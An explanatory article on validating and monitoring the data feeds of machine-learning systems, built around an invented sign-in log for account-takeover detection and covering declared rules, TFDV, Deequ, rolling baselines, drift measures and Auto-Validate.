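# Validating and monitoring the data sources that feed AI systems

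## How data reaches an AI system and how it goes wrong

Data validation is the testing of data before a machine-learning model uses it. A model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so errors in the examples become errors in the model. A deployed model also gives wrong answers when its inputs are wrong, so organisations continuously monitor their data sources for broken, missing or forged records. In *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021) cite one estimate that preparing data takes 45 per cent of the total time needed to build these systems, and others of 80 to 90 per cent. Undetected errors can cancel out the speed or accuracy gained from a better algorithm. For this reason, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that data should be treated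 as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

A feed is a data source and the records it regularly delivers to an AI system. A batch is the set of records that arrive in one period, such as a day. A feature is one measured property of a record that a model uses as input.

The running example is the sign-in logs of a fictitious company, with invented figures. The company wants to catch account takeover, in which an intruder signs in with somebody else's password. Each sign-in creates a log record, and a model scores each record for the chance that the person signing in is not the account's owner. The feed averages 100,000 sign-ins per weekday, with a standard deviation of 5,000, so roughly two weekdays in three have between 95,000 and 105,000. On an average weekday, 4,000 sign-ins come from one remote-access gateway, the machine through which staff connect from outside the office.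 Laptops account for 70 per cent of sign-ins and phones for 30 per cent.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection service works along these lines. Its documentation defines sign-in risk as the probability that a request does not come from the account's authorised owner. One detection stores each user's past sign-ins and flags any network address, location, device or browser unfamiliar for that user. Microsoft keeps this detection off for new users for at least five days, until the system has enough history to compare with.

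### From the source to the model

Steidl, Felderer and Ramler (2023), in *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 151 publications and interviewed nine people from universities and industry. They divide the work of keeping a model in service into data handling, model learning, software development and system operations. Most of the steps a record goes through are part of data handling, and the record can be checked at each one.

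When an employee types a password, a sign-in server checks it and writes one line to a log, recording the time, account, network address, device type and outcome. At the source, an organisation needs to check that every server that should be sending logs is doing so. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's government guidance on systems that gather security logs, describes an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that manage accounts in many corporate networks, so the system misses events on the other two.

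A small forwarding program then copies new lines across the network to a central collector. Lines can get lost on the way, arrive twice, or arrive hours late. A check at the collector compares the number of lines sent with the number received and measures the delay. The collector can also test whether anyone has altered the lines in transit.

Next, a parser splits each line of text into named fields. Products record the same fact in different ways. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions logs from different time zones, and a sender's address that appears as "src_ip" in one log and "sourceAddress" in another. Time zones matter for sign-ins because Microsoft, for example, has a detection for pairs of sign-ins whose locations are too far apart for the time between them. A two-hour error in one log would make a two-and-a-half-hour train ride look like a half-hour trip. After parsing, a program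 can test each record against a schema, which lists the fields a feed must contain and their types and permitted values. The share of lines the parser failed to read is also worth tracking.

A transformation program then turns these fields into the features the model uses, such as the number of failed attempts on the account in the past hour or the distance from the previous sign-in. A negative distance, or a day on which every distance is zero, points to an error in this program that inspecting the raw log would not reveal. A check at this stage can compare the features with a baseline, which is a record of the feed's past behaviour.

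The transformation program writes the finished records to storage, where a check can examine the whole batch for size, empty fields and duplicates. The model then scores the records, and engineers later train its next version on them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), a paper on validation in production systems, calls the boundary between these two uses blurry because the same pipeline scores incoming records and then retrains on the latest batch.

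One bad record can therefore do damage twice: it gets a wrong score today, and it becomes a wrong example for the next model. A check before scoring has to finish while the employee waits at the sign-in page, but a check before training can take hours.

Engineers usually test a retrained model on a hold-out set, examples kept back from training, before deploying it. This test is necessary, but *Moving Fast With Broken Data* explains that it can pass a bad model because the hold-out set probably has the same corruption as the training set. Suppose the device field in the sign-in feed is empty for a month. The retrained model learns to work without device type, and the test doesn't reveal the problem because the hold-out records lack device type too. The model then catches fewer account takeovers than its predecessor did when the field was full. Only a check on the data itself would have found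 the empty field before training.

### Four ways a feed fails

A fault is an error in producing or handling data that changes a field's content, format or meaning. In the sign-in feed, a software update might change the unit for the distance between sign-ins from kilometres to miles. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) lists less obvious cases, such as a language code that changes from "en-us" to "en-US". A human reader would hardly notice, but a program that compares text exactly treats "en-US" as a new value.

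Silence means that data stops arriving from all or part of a source. If the forwarding program on the remote-access gateway crashes, 4,000 sign-ins a day disappear from the feed while the rest arrive as usual. The model keeps scoring the sign-ins it receives, but it doesn't score an intruder who comes in through the gateway.

Drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data, without anyone intending harm. For example, if the company issues phones to its sales staff, the phone share of sign-ins might climb from 30 to 45 per cent over a few months. Every record is correct, but the model learned from the old mix of sign-ins. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) uses the word more broadly and counts a change from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift. It is more useful to class such a change as a fault, because engineers can repair a fault at its source, while drift usually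 requires a new model.

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data to change what a model learns or does. For example, an intruder with a stolen password could sign in from the same foreign address every day for weeks and do nothing else, until a model that monitors logins treats the address as familiar for that account.

The cause of a change is often hard to identify from the data alone. A jump in the share of records labeled as coming from phones could be due to new phones, an update that mislabels laptops as phones, a lost laptop log, or an attacker's script that imitates phones.

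Ordinary software monitoring catches little of this. It tracks whether programs are running, how fast they respond and whether they report errors. A distance in miles is still a number, so the nightly job multiplies it, stores it and finishes without error. The job also finishes normally when it receives 96,000 records instead of 100,000. Drift and poisoning can consist entirely of valid records. Some bad data does stop a program, as in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, but a model will generally return a score for any input of the right shape. The company may not discover that a score was wrong for weeks, until it learns which sign-ins were takeovers.

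### Security operations and machine learning

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe three tiers of analysts. The first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied an American supercomputing centre whose SOC has only nine members for thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users.

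Nobody can read the logs of thousands of servers by hand, so a SOC relies on a security information and event management (SIEM) system to collect, search and correlate telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers, networks and services send for monitoring. The SIEM applies rules to this telemetry. For example, a rule might raise an alert when twenty failed passwords and then a successful one come from the same address. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that automated SIEM alerts trigger a response at 78 per cent of respondents' SOCs, second only to alerts from endpoint security tools, at 86 per cent. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SIEM with incomplete or inconsistent logs will raise no alert during some real attacks, and a team that has come to rely on its alerts may not look elsewhere.

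Rules work for attacks that somebody has already described. Machine-learning detection replaces or supplements those rules with a model. Engineers train the model either on past examples of attacks and honest activity, or on normal behaviour alone so that it can flag anything unusual. The takeover model in the running example is one such detector, and its input is the same telemetry that feeds the SIEM. In Crowley's survey, 79 per cent of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent have made them a defined part of the SOC's work. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they do not show how many SOCs use them for detection.

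### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detector identifies attacks or broken feeds. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Making a detector more sensitive normally raises recall and lowers precision.

High precision is very hard to reach when the problem is rare. Suppose that ten of the company's 100,000 daily sign-ins are takeovers, and that the model catches nine of them, a recall of 90 per cent, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sign-ins. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only nine of the roughly 1,009 alarms the analysts get are true, a precision of 0.9 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 honest sign-ins. Ndichu and colleagues trace the formal version of this argument, the base-rate fallacy, to the security researcher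 Axelsson and regard it as a main reason why analysts are still overwhelmed by alerts.

Yang and colleagues measured the problem on 115 million network alerts from one research centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01 per cent of all alerts related to successful attacks. Network alerts could not have detected four of the eleven successful attacks in the period. The centre's network is unusually open, so other SOCs may see different numbers.

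The 0.01 per cent precision also depends on what counts as a true alarm. At least 27 per cent of the alerts concerned real attacks that failed, and 49 per cent matched real events that had a legitimate explanation. If failed attacks count as true alarms, precision rises to at least 27 per cent. Alarms about data raise the same difficulty. An alarm that fires when the phone share climbs to 45 per cent is correct about the data, but whether it counts as a true alarm depends on whether the model's scores got worse.

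### Five views of what to check

In the simplest approach, engineers write rules for what each field may contain, and a program flags every record or batch that breaks them. A program can instead learn from the feed's history how many records usually arrive on a weekday and what they look like, then flag the days that differ. Origin and integrity checks use provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way, to establish that a feed comes from its proper source and that nobody has altered it. Security teams give priority to the health of their logs, making sure that every machine that should be sending telemetry is sending all of it on time. Other engineers monitor the model's results because they think a change in the data matters only if the model gets worse.

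## Checking data against declared rules

The people who run a company's sign-in servers know, without studying months of sign-ins, that every sign-in belongs to an account and that a distance cannot be negative. Supporters of declared rules want these people to write such facts as rules that a program can test, and want the program to refuse any data that breaks a rule.

Programs that process a data feed rely on assumptions about its contents, usually without testing them. Databases have long let designers declare rules, such as that a field may not be empty or that a customer number may not occur twice, and they reject records that break those rules. Much of the data that feeds AI systems never passes through such a check. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange et al., 2018) describes companies whose data often has no schema, so each application has to interpret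 it separately.

Rules can also catch errors that were present before monitoring began. If the device field was already empty, a check that learns from past data will treat an empty field as normal, but a rule that requires a device type will flag the first batch.

### Five rules for the sign-in feed

The engineers of the company in the running example might write these rules:

1. Every record has an event number, a time, an account, a network address, a device type and an outcome.
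2. The device type is "laptop" or "phone".
3. The distance from the previous sign-in is between 0 and 20,040 kilometres (about half the earth's circumference, and so the farthest apart two places can be).
4. No event number occurs twice.
5. A weekday's batch contains at least 80,000 records, which is four standard deviations below the average.

Suppose a software update makes the sign-in servers write "notebook" where they used to write "laptop". About 70,000 records a day then break rule 2, and the alarm shows the engineers which field is affected and the unfamiliar value. Without the rule, the model would receive a device type that was not in its training data for 70 per cent of sign-ins.

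Now suppose the update changes the distance from kilometres to miles. A journey of 300 kilometres becomes 186, which rule 3 accepts, as it does every other distance in miles. The data passes all five rules, but the model was trained on distances in kilometres, so it now underestimates each journey by more than a third.

Somebody who knew the company well could have prevented this by adding a sixth rule. If its two offices are 300 kilometres apart and staff travel between them every day, the most common distance other than zero should be about 300. The data would have broken that rule on the day of the update, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

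### TensorFlow Data Validation

TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), an open-source library from Google, gives engineers a first draft of the rules. Zinkevich and colleagues described the system in 2019, when hundreds of Google's product teams were using it to check several petabytes of data a day.

TFDV first computes statistics for a batch. It counts the records that contain a value for each feature, calculates the minimum, maximum and mean of each numerical feature, and counts how often each value of a text feature occurs. The later steps work on this summary, so checking 100,000 sign-ins means comparing a fairly small set of numbers.

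TFDV infers a draft schema from the statistics of an early batch. For each feature, the schema can specify a type, the minimum share of records that must contain it, how many values one record may hold, and which values are permitted. If every record in the early batch has a device type, and the only types are "laptop" and "phone", the draft schema will contain rule 2 and the part of rule 1 that concerns devices. The data alone could not supply rule 3, because if the longest journey in that batch was 9,000 kilometres, nothing in it shows that 12,000 is also possible.

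An engineer then corrects and approves the draft. The engineer can also label each feature with its stage, from planned through production to deprecated, because a missing value does more harm in a feature that a live model uses than in an experimental one.

From then on, TFDV computes the same statistics for every new batch and compares them with the approved schema. If they disagree, either the data or the schema can be wrong, and as Whang and colleagues explain, the user decides which to change. For example, the user would correct "notebook" at the source, but would add "tablet" to the permitted values when the company hands out tablets.

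A batch can obey the schema and still differ from the model's training data, often because different programs prepare the training and live data. TFDV therefore lets engineers limit how much a feature's distribution may differ between training and live data, and set a similar limit for consecutive batches.

One Google team, which used machine learning to improve how apps collect customer feedback, found a serious error this way. A text feature had values in the live data that never occurred in the training data, because the live program wrote them in lower case and the training program wrote them with capitals inside the words. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model improved measurably, although Zinkevich and colleagues do not say by how much. Another team was moving to a new machine-learning platform when validation showed that a large share of its training data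 lacked some features. The team traced the missing features to a bug in the program that generated the data.

Finally, TFDV can generate artificial records that obey the schema, and engineers can run their training code on them. Suppose the code for the takeover model takes the logarithm of the distance between sign-ins. The schema permits a distance of zero, so some artificial records include that value. Zero has no logarithm, so the test fails before any real data reaches the code. An engineer can then change the code or tighten the schema. In this case the code is wrong, since anybody who signs in twice from the same desk has a distance of zero.

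Engineers can also test the schema. *Jenga*, a framework for studying how data errors affect a model's predictions, includes automatic stress tests for rules written in TFDV. For the sign-in feed, such a test might empty the device field in half the records of a good batch and check that validation reports an error.

### Deequ

Programmers write unit tests, short programs that check that software works as it should. Deequ, the Amazon library that Schelter and colleagues presented in 2018, applies the same idea to data. An engineer writes each rule as a line of code, such as `isComplete("deviceType")`, and chooses whether a failure counts as a warning or an error.

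Because the rules are code, they can use information from elsewhere. In an example from Schelter and colleagues, a video service's check on its viewing logs queries another system for the number of titles the service offers, then tests that the logs contain no more titles than that. The check also compares the size of each new batch with earlier ones. It raises a warning if the size is more than three standard deviations from the average and an error if it is more than four.

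Deequ translates every rule into a metric, which is a number computed from the data, and a condition on that number. Three of these metrics cover most of the sign-in rules:

- Completeness is the share of records that have a value in a field. Rule 1 requires a completeness of 1 for each of its six fields.
- Compliance is the share of records that satisfy a condition. Rule 3 requires a compliance of 1 for distances between 0 and 20,040.
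- Uniqueness is the number of values that occur exactly once, divided by the number of different values. If three records have the event numbers 7, 7 and 8, there are two different values and only one of them occurs once, so uniqueness is 1/2. Rule 4 requires 1.

When a rule fails, Deequ also reports the value of the metric that the rule checked. In the video example, an engineer would see that only 83.3 per cent of records had a permitted value in the priority field.

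Deequ can also test whether fields still agree with each other, by training a small model to predict one field from others and measuring how well it does. On 845,000 fashion products from ten brands, the model predicted the brand from the product's name alone with an F1 score of over 97 per cent (F1 combines precision and recall). A sharp fall in that score would suggest that some products now have the wrong brand, even if every brand name in the field is valid. The company could use the same method to predict the country of a sign-in from its network address.

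A feed grows every day, and recomputing each metric from all past records would take longer every time. Deequ instead stores a small state *S* and updates it with the new records Δ*D*:

*S*(*t*) = *f*(Δ*D*(*t*), *S*(*t* − 1))

It then computes the metric from the state alone. For completeness, the state is the number of records with a value and the total number of records. Say the company has 1,000,000 sign-ins after ten weekdays, of which 999,000 have a device type. On the eleventh day, 100,000 more arrive and only 60,000 of them have one. The new completeness is (999,000 + 60,000) / (1,000,000 + 100,000), or 96.3 per cent.

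A rule requiring 95 per cent completeness over the whole dataset would pass, even though 40 per cent of the day's records lack a device type. Deequ also computes completeness for the new records alone, and the same rule applied to that figure would fail.

Schelter and colleagues measured how much time the incremental method saves on a catalogue of 120 million products, added in ten parts. For size and completeness, the time per update stayed constant, while the time for a full recomputation grew with the catalogue. Uniqueness requires more resources because the state has to hold a count for every distinct value. For brand and material, which have few distinct values, the incremental method became faster after three or four parts. For the product number it was always slower, because every number was new and the state became a copy of the whole column. The same applies to event numbers, so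 rule 4 would require the most resources of the five.

The 2018 method handles only datasets that grow as new data is added. In *Differential Data Quality Verification on Partitioned Data*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues later extended it to datasets stored in separate parts, such as one per day.

### The tools in 2026

Google has stopped developing new features for TFDV. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) announced in March that Google would limit its work on the library to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates, and critical fixes from outside contributors. The library remains usable. The version table for Google's *TFX*, the larger system that includes TFDV, pairs TFDV 1.21.0 with the current TensorFlow, and piwheels' *tensorflow-metadata* page dates the release of the matching schema library to 9 June 2026.

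Deequ is in active development. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, built its Glue Data Quality service on it and was still adding features in July 2026. Customers write rules in a simple language or ask the service to recommend some. The current version of AWS Labs' *deequ* includes that language, so a company can keep its rules if it leaves the paid service. Release notes from March 2026 list new rules that check the number of fields in a dataset and whether its schema matches a reference.

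A third library, Great Expectations, gives its rules names that read almost like sentences, such as `expect_column_values_to_not_be_null`. Its hosted service was withdrawn from public sale on 1 June 2026, when it became part of a platform owned by the analytics company FICO. The data-integration company Fivetran (2026) announced that it would take over and continue to maintain the open-source library.

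Companies also combine these tools. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025) describes a system for regulated industries that uses TFDV to compare a dataset's statistics with a schema, and Great Expectations for rules that people can easily read and keep under version control.

### A renamed field and eleven days of wrong counts

Many companies still run feeds without any such rules. In *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, Arun (September 2026) describes what happened at InMarket, an advertising-data company where Arun was a senior data engineer. InMarket processed records of advertisements and phone locations, and counted the people in each audience its clients wanted to reach. Clients used these counts to set their budgets.

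An advertising network that supplied some of InMarket's records renamed a field and added a new one without notice. InMarket's program used the old field to match records, so the matching failed and the audience counts collapsed, but every job finished without an error. The counts were 40 per cent wrong for 11 days and no alert fired. InMarket found out because a client noticed that a campaign was performing badly.

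A rule like rule 1 would have caught this in the first batch, because the network's records no longer had a field with the required name. A rule against undeclared fields would also have caught the new field. The check has to run on the raw records, before any program tries to match them, which is where Arun now runs it. If several suppliers share one feed, the check also has to run on each supplier's records separately. Otherwise, a network that supplied 3 per cent of the records could rename any field without breaking a rule that tolerates 5 per cent missing values.

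Arun concludes that the company had been checking structure when it should have been checking meaning. The remedy, a schema check, does not quite match this conclusion, because the missing field it catches is a structural fault. If the network had kept the field's name but changed its unit, the data would have passed the same check. Arun now also tracks the audience counts themselves, which could reveal either kind of error.

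In another incident at InMarket, a feed from mobile apps stopped. The program processed an empty folder, wrote an empty result and reported success. The company lost three days of audience data before a client saw zeros on a dashboard. A minimum batch size, as in rule 5, would have caught this on the first day.

The advertising network knew about its change before anyone at InMarket did. A data contract is a written agreement that requires the producer of a feed to tell its consumers about such changes. It usually contains the schema, delivery times and a notice period for changes. In the running example, the sign-in server team might promise the takeover model team two weeks' notice before changing any of the six fields in rule 1.

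A contract works best if both the producer and the consumer use software to enforce it. Schelter and colleagues report that Amazon's teams benefited when the producer and consumers of a dataset used the same library, because the producer could adopt the consumers' rules and run them earlier. Some producers withheld data that failed the checks. Consumers still need their own checks, since a producer can forget the contract. Security teams also get many of their logs from commercial software, and a vendor is unlikely to negotiate with each customer before changing a log format in an update.

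### The cost of writing and updating rules

Engineers have to write rules one column at a time, which Song and He consider too slow for large collections of data. Each record in Amazon's product catalogue, for example, has several hundred attributes. TFDV and Deequ can both propose rules from existing data, but Song and He point out that these rules must also hold for future data.

Schelter and colleagues tested Deequ's rule suggestions on the profiles of 5,180 Twitter users. Deequ proposed rules from a random tenth of the profiles, and the researchers checked them on the rest. Nearly all the rules held. One that permitted only the ten languages in the sample failed for just under 1 per cent of the remaining users, because the sample had missed rarer languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. Deequ also proposed a rule that no two users could have posted the same number of messages, which was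 true of the small sample only by chance. It discarded this rule using a second model, which estimates from a column's name whether its values are likely to be unique.

The failed language rule was still useful because it led the researchers to find the same language under two spellings, "en-gb" and "en-GB". A person has to review the proposed rules, but that takes less time than writing them all.

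Some rules already exist as short tests of the data. Data scientists often develop models in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and write these tests as they go. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) identifies several such tests and proposes using them to write the schema when the model goes into service.

Rules also go out of date. When the company hands out tablets, every sign-in from a tablet breaks rule 2 until somebody edits it. The edit takes a minute, and the alarm is useful because a model trained only on sign-ins from laptops and phones has not learned to handle those from tablets.

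Rule 5 holds up less well over time. On a public holiday, perhaps 30,000 people sign in, and the rule raises a false alarm. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* reports that most validation methods raise false alarms on days such as Black Friday, when people expect unusual numbers. Missing a real problem is more dangerous. If the company doubles in size and daily sign-ins rise to 200,000, half the feed can disappear and the count will still be above the minimum of 80,000.

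The rules need this upkeep, but they produce alarms that engineers can understand at once. An alarm under rule 2 lists the field, the forbidden value and the number of records affected, and an engineer can confirm it by opening the raw log. The checks also take little computing time. Schelter and colleagues used five machines to compute the size of the 120-million-product catalogue and the completeness of five of its columns in a single pass, which took less than a minute.

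For a feed with a few dozen fields, the work they require is a weak reason to go without rules. A bigger problem is that rules miss some errors. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* calls schema validation "necessary but not sufficient", because most machine-learning pipelines already have some and many still receive corrupted data. Rules miss the change from kilometres to miles. They also miss the crash of the remote-access gateway, because the batch still has 96,000 records and needs only 80,000.

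A tighter minimum would catch the crash but would also fail on many ordinary days. AWS offers thresholds that move with the feed, and its documentation gives the example `RowCount > avg(last(10))`, which requires each batch to have more rows than the average of the last ten. As written, this rule would fail on about half of all weekdays for the sign-in feed. The engineers would have to allow a margin below the average, and they can only choose a sensible one by looking at how much the feed has varied.

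## Learning what is normal from a feed's own history

A program can set that margin by measuring how much past batches have differed from one another, so nobody has to guess a figure for each field or revise it when the company grows.

Learning a baseline this way makes the most sense when there are too many fields for people to write rules for. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes this problem at Meta, where a single model can use tens of thousands of features. Meta already had schema validation and hand-written rules like those developed at Google and Amazon, but its engineers could not keep the rules up to date as the data changed and colleagues left. Many maintained features that someone else had created, so they did not know which values were plausible.

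Even experienced programmers are slow at writing validation patterns by hand and often get them wrong. Song and He asked five programmers, each with at least five years' experience, to write patterns that would match all valid values in 20 columns of text. Two failed completely. The other three took 117 seconds per column on average, and only 47 per cent of their patterns accepted all the valid data that came later. At that rate, one person would need 650 hours to cover 20,000 features, and more than half of the patterns would raise false alarms.

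### Batch metrics and rolling bands

To learn a baseline, a program first reduces each batch to a few metrics. For the sign-in feed, these might be the number of records, the share of records with no device type, the mean distance from the previous sign-in and the number of distinct accounts. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) also uses the median, minimum and maximum of numerical fields, and the average length of text fields. The program stores these metrics for each day, so after 30 days it has 30 values for each metric.

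Some metrics never change. Tu and colleagues give the example of a table with one row for each American state. If every past batch had exactly 50 rows, a batch with ten is almost certainly wrong. Most metrics do vary, and the usual check for them is a rolling band, which the program recalculates every day from recent values. If *Q*(*t*) is the value of a metric on day *t*, a seven-day band is:

mean of *Q*(*t* − 1), …, *Q*(*t* − 7) ± *z* × *σ*

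Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the same seven values, and *z* is how many standard deviations a new value may lie from the mean before the program raises an alarm.

With *z* = 3, the weekday band for the sign-in feed is 100,000 ± 3 × 5,000, or 85,000 to 115,000. A batch of 80,000 records raises an alarm because it is four standard deviations below the mean. If the company doubles in size, the band moves up too, unlike the fixed minimum in rule 5.

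A band can also catch the change from kilometres to miles that passed all five declared rules, even if nobody anticipated that error. Suppose the daily mean distance between sign-ins averages 20 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. After the update the mean falls to 12.4, which is 7.6 standard deviations below the average.

The remote-access gateway's crash still goes unnoticed, because 96,000 records is only 0.8 standard deviations below the average. A band on the gateway's own count would catch it at once, since that count falls from about 4,000 to zero. Somebody still has to decide which metrics the program computes, and for which parts of the feed.

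### Weekends and holidays

Suppose the company has about 100,000 sign-ins each weekday but only 20,000 each Saturday and Sunday. Over a seven-day window, the mean is about 77,000 and the standard deviation about 36,000. Three standard deviations below the mean is a negative number, so even an empty batch would pass.

If the engineers left weekends out of the baseline, the band would work again for weekdays, but every Saturday would be 16 standard deviations low, so weekends need their own baseline. Public holidays are harder because they are rare and fall on different days of the week. A holiday with 30,000 sign-ins sets off a false alarm, as it did under rule 5, and then enters the baseline for the following days. With one value of 30,000 and four of 100,000, the mean is 86,000 and the standard deviation is 28,000. The band then runs from 2,000 to 170,000, so for a week the feed could lose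 nearly all its records without setting off an alarm.

Tu and colleagues remove weekly cycles by differencing, which here means subtracting the value seven days earlier from each day's value. Monday's value minus the previous Monday's, for example, should be close to zero. The program does this only if a statistical test finds that the metric does not vary around a stable level. It tries gaps of one day, two days and so on, which also deals with steady growth, and ignores the metric if no gap produces a stable series.

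Differencing makes the check less sensitive, because the counts on both Mondays vary. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 5,000, or about 7,100. A drop to 80,000 is only 2.8 standard deviations low, so a band with *z* = 3 misses it. A Monday holiday also raises two false alarms, one on the day and one a week later, when the count seems to jump by 70,000.

Redyuk, Kaoudi and colleagues took another approach in *Automating Data Quality Validation for Dynamic Data Ingestion* (2021), which doesn't require specifying a weekly cycle. Their method computes seven metrics for each feature: completeness, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. A feed with 30 features therefore produces 210 numbers per batch. The program treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point and measures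 how far the new point is from its nearest neighbours among past batches. A Saturday's batch lies close to those from earlier Saturdays, so it raises no alarm. A holiday's batch will raise an alarm only until the history contains similar holidays.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A feature's distribution can change while its mean stays the same. If short journeys became shorter and long ones longer, the mean distance between sign-ins might stay at 20 kilometres. Statistical distance measures instead compare the whole distribution of a feature in a new batch with its distribution in a baseline.

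The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does this for numbers. For any value *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of baseline records with a value of at most *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share in the new batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|, over all *x*

For example, if 80 per cent of baseline sign-ins are within 10 kilometres of the previous one and 68 per cent of those in today's batch are, the gap at 10 kilometres is 0.12. If no other distance has a larger gap, *D* is 0.12.

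For categories such as device types, let *p*ᵢ be the share of category *i* in the baseline and *q*ᵢ its share in the new batch. The population stability index adds up a term for each category, and a simpler measure takes the largest change in any category's share:

index = sum of (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

largest change = max |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

When the sales staff get their phones, the split between laptops and phones moves from 70/30 to 55/45. Laptops contribute (0.55 − 0.70) × ln(0.55 / 0.70) = 0.036 to the index, and phones contribute (0.45 − 0.30) × ln(0.45 / 0.30) = 0.061. The index is about 0.097, and the largest change in share is 0.15. The index also works for numbers if the program first sorts them into bins. It has no finite value when a category is missing from either the old or the new data, so programs usually replace a share of zero with a very small number.

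Whether this change raises an alarm depends on the threshold. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for the index, and 0.097 is less than half of that. Tu and colleagues reproduce an example configuration from TensorFlow Data Validation that limits the largest change in a payment-type field to 0.01. The change in device types is 15 times that limit. Neither threshold accounts for how much the model depends on device type.

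The choice of baseline affects whether a check detects gradual change. If the phone share climbs steadily from 30 to 45 per cent over 60 weekdays, it rises by only 0.0025 a day. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, comparing each batch with the previous one will never raise an alarm, but comparing it with the training data will do so after about four days.

Small batches cause false alarms because the shares vary by chance. Singh measured this on a public income dataset with 14 features. Each daily batch in the 30-day simulation was a random sample from the same data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when the batches had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records and on 1.6 days with 200. Larger batches caused almost no alarms. Fifty records in ten bins is about five per bin, so one or two records more or less change a bin's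 share substantially. This would not affect the whole sign-in feed, but it could affect a separate check on a small branch office.

A significance test based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days in 30 at every batch size. This is surprisingly low, because a test at the 5 per cent level should raise them on about 1.5 days in 30 even with a single feature. Many features in the dataset have only a few possible values, which makes the test less likely to raise an alarm, so results might be worse on other data. Singh reports that a stricter significance level substantially reduces false alarms but misses more drift. However, the detailed results for this test list the same number of false alarms at both levels.

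The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test worked poorly for Meta's engineers. They summarised each feature by its percentiles, compared these with their averages over the past week, and looked for the largest difference. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* explains that outliers in 1 per cent of records could produce a large difference while the model's predictions hardly changed. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, worked better because it adds up all the differences between the two distributions instead of taking the largest. But the team had to resample the data many times to judge whether each distance was unusual, which was too slow for datasets with hundreds of thousands of columns.

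### Auto-Validate

Distance measures are little use for a text field such as a timestamp, where nearly every value is new. Text fields are common. Song and He found text in 75 per cent of 7 million columns sampled from a Microsoft data lake, a large store of files from many different systems. Their 2021 system, Auto-Validate, learns a pattern for a text field and checks whether new values match it.

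It is hard to choose a pattern that is neither too narrow nor too broad. Suppose an engineer gives the program a sample of sign-in times from shortly after nine one morning, such as "9/12/2019 9:07:45 AM". A pattern that requires "AM" matches the sample but will raise a false alarm after noon. A pattern that allows only one digit for the hour also matches, but it will raise a false alarm at ten o'clock. Song and He count more than 3 billion possible patterns for a column of this kind.

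Auto-Validate therefore looks at other columns in the data lake. A program usually writes all the values in a column in one format, so a good pattern should match either all of them or none. The *impurity* of a pattern in a column is the share of values that do not match it. In one example, a column contains 12 times between 9:00 AM and 12:30 PM. Two end in "PM", so a pattern that requires "AM" has an impurity of 2/12. Eight have two-digit hours, so a pattern that allows only one digit for the hour has an impurity of 8/12. A pattern that allows one or more digits for the hour and any two letters at the end matches every value, so its impurity is zero.

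The system estimates how often a pattern would raise a false alarm by averaging the pattern's impurity over all columns that contain at least one match. If a pattern matches 4,800 columns perfectly and has an impurity of 1 per cent in another 200, the estimate is 0.04 per cent. The system then picks the pattern with the lowest estimate from those that fit the sample and appear in at least, say, 100 columns.

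Real columns are often messier. Some join several items, such as a number, two timestamps and a status message, in a combination found nowhere else in the lake. The system splits these columns into parts and finds a pattern for each part. Other columns contain occasional special values, such as a dash for missing data. For these, the system accepts a small share of non-matching values and raises an alarm only if a statistical test shows that the share has grown, for example from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent.

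Song and He tested the system on 1,000 columns from the data lake. It learned a pattern from the first 10 per cent of each column and then checked the remaining 90 per cent, where any alarm counted as false. It also checked the other columns against that pattern, which should have raised an alarm because the same mismatch occurs when a supplier changes the order of the fields. Useful patterns existed for only 571 of the columns, partly because many of the rest contained ordinary language. For these 571, recall was 0.88 and precision was 0.96, which in this test means that 4 per cent of the patterns raised a false alarm. The rules that TensorFlow Data Validation suggested raised false alarms on more than 90 per cent of text columns, and Deequ's on more than 20 per cent, because they mostly listed the values seen so far.

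The effect on models is less clear. In 11 public prediction tasks, Song and He swapped text columns in the test data but not in the training data, which made predictions up to 78 per cent worse. Auto-Validate detected the swap in eight tasks but missed it in the other three, including the one with the 78 per cent drop.

A pattern is also the wrong check for a field with a short list of permitted values. If a feed switches from "laptop" to "notebook", a pattern could easily accept both because both contain only letters. Checking against a declared list catches the change immediately.

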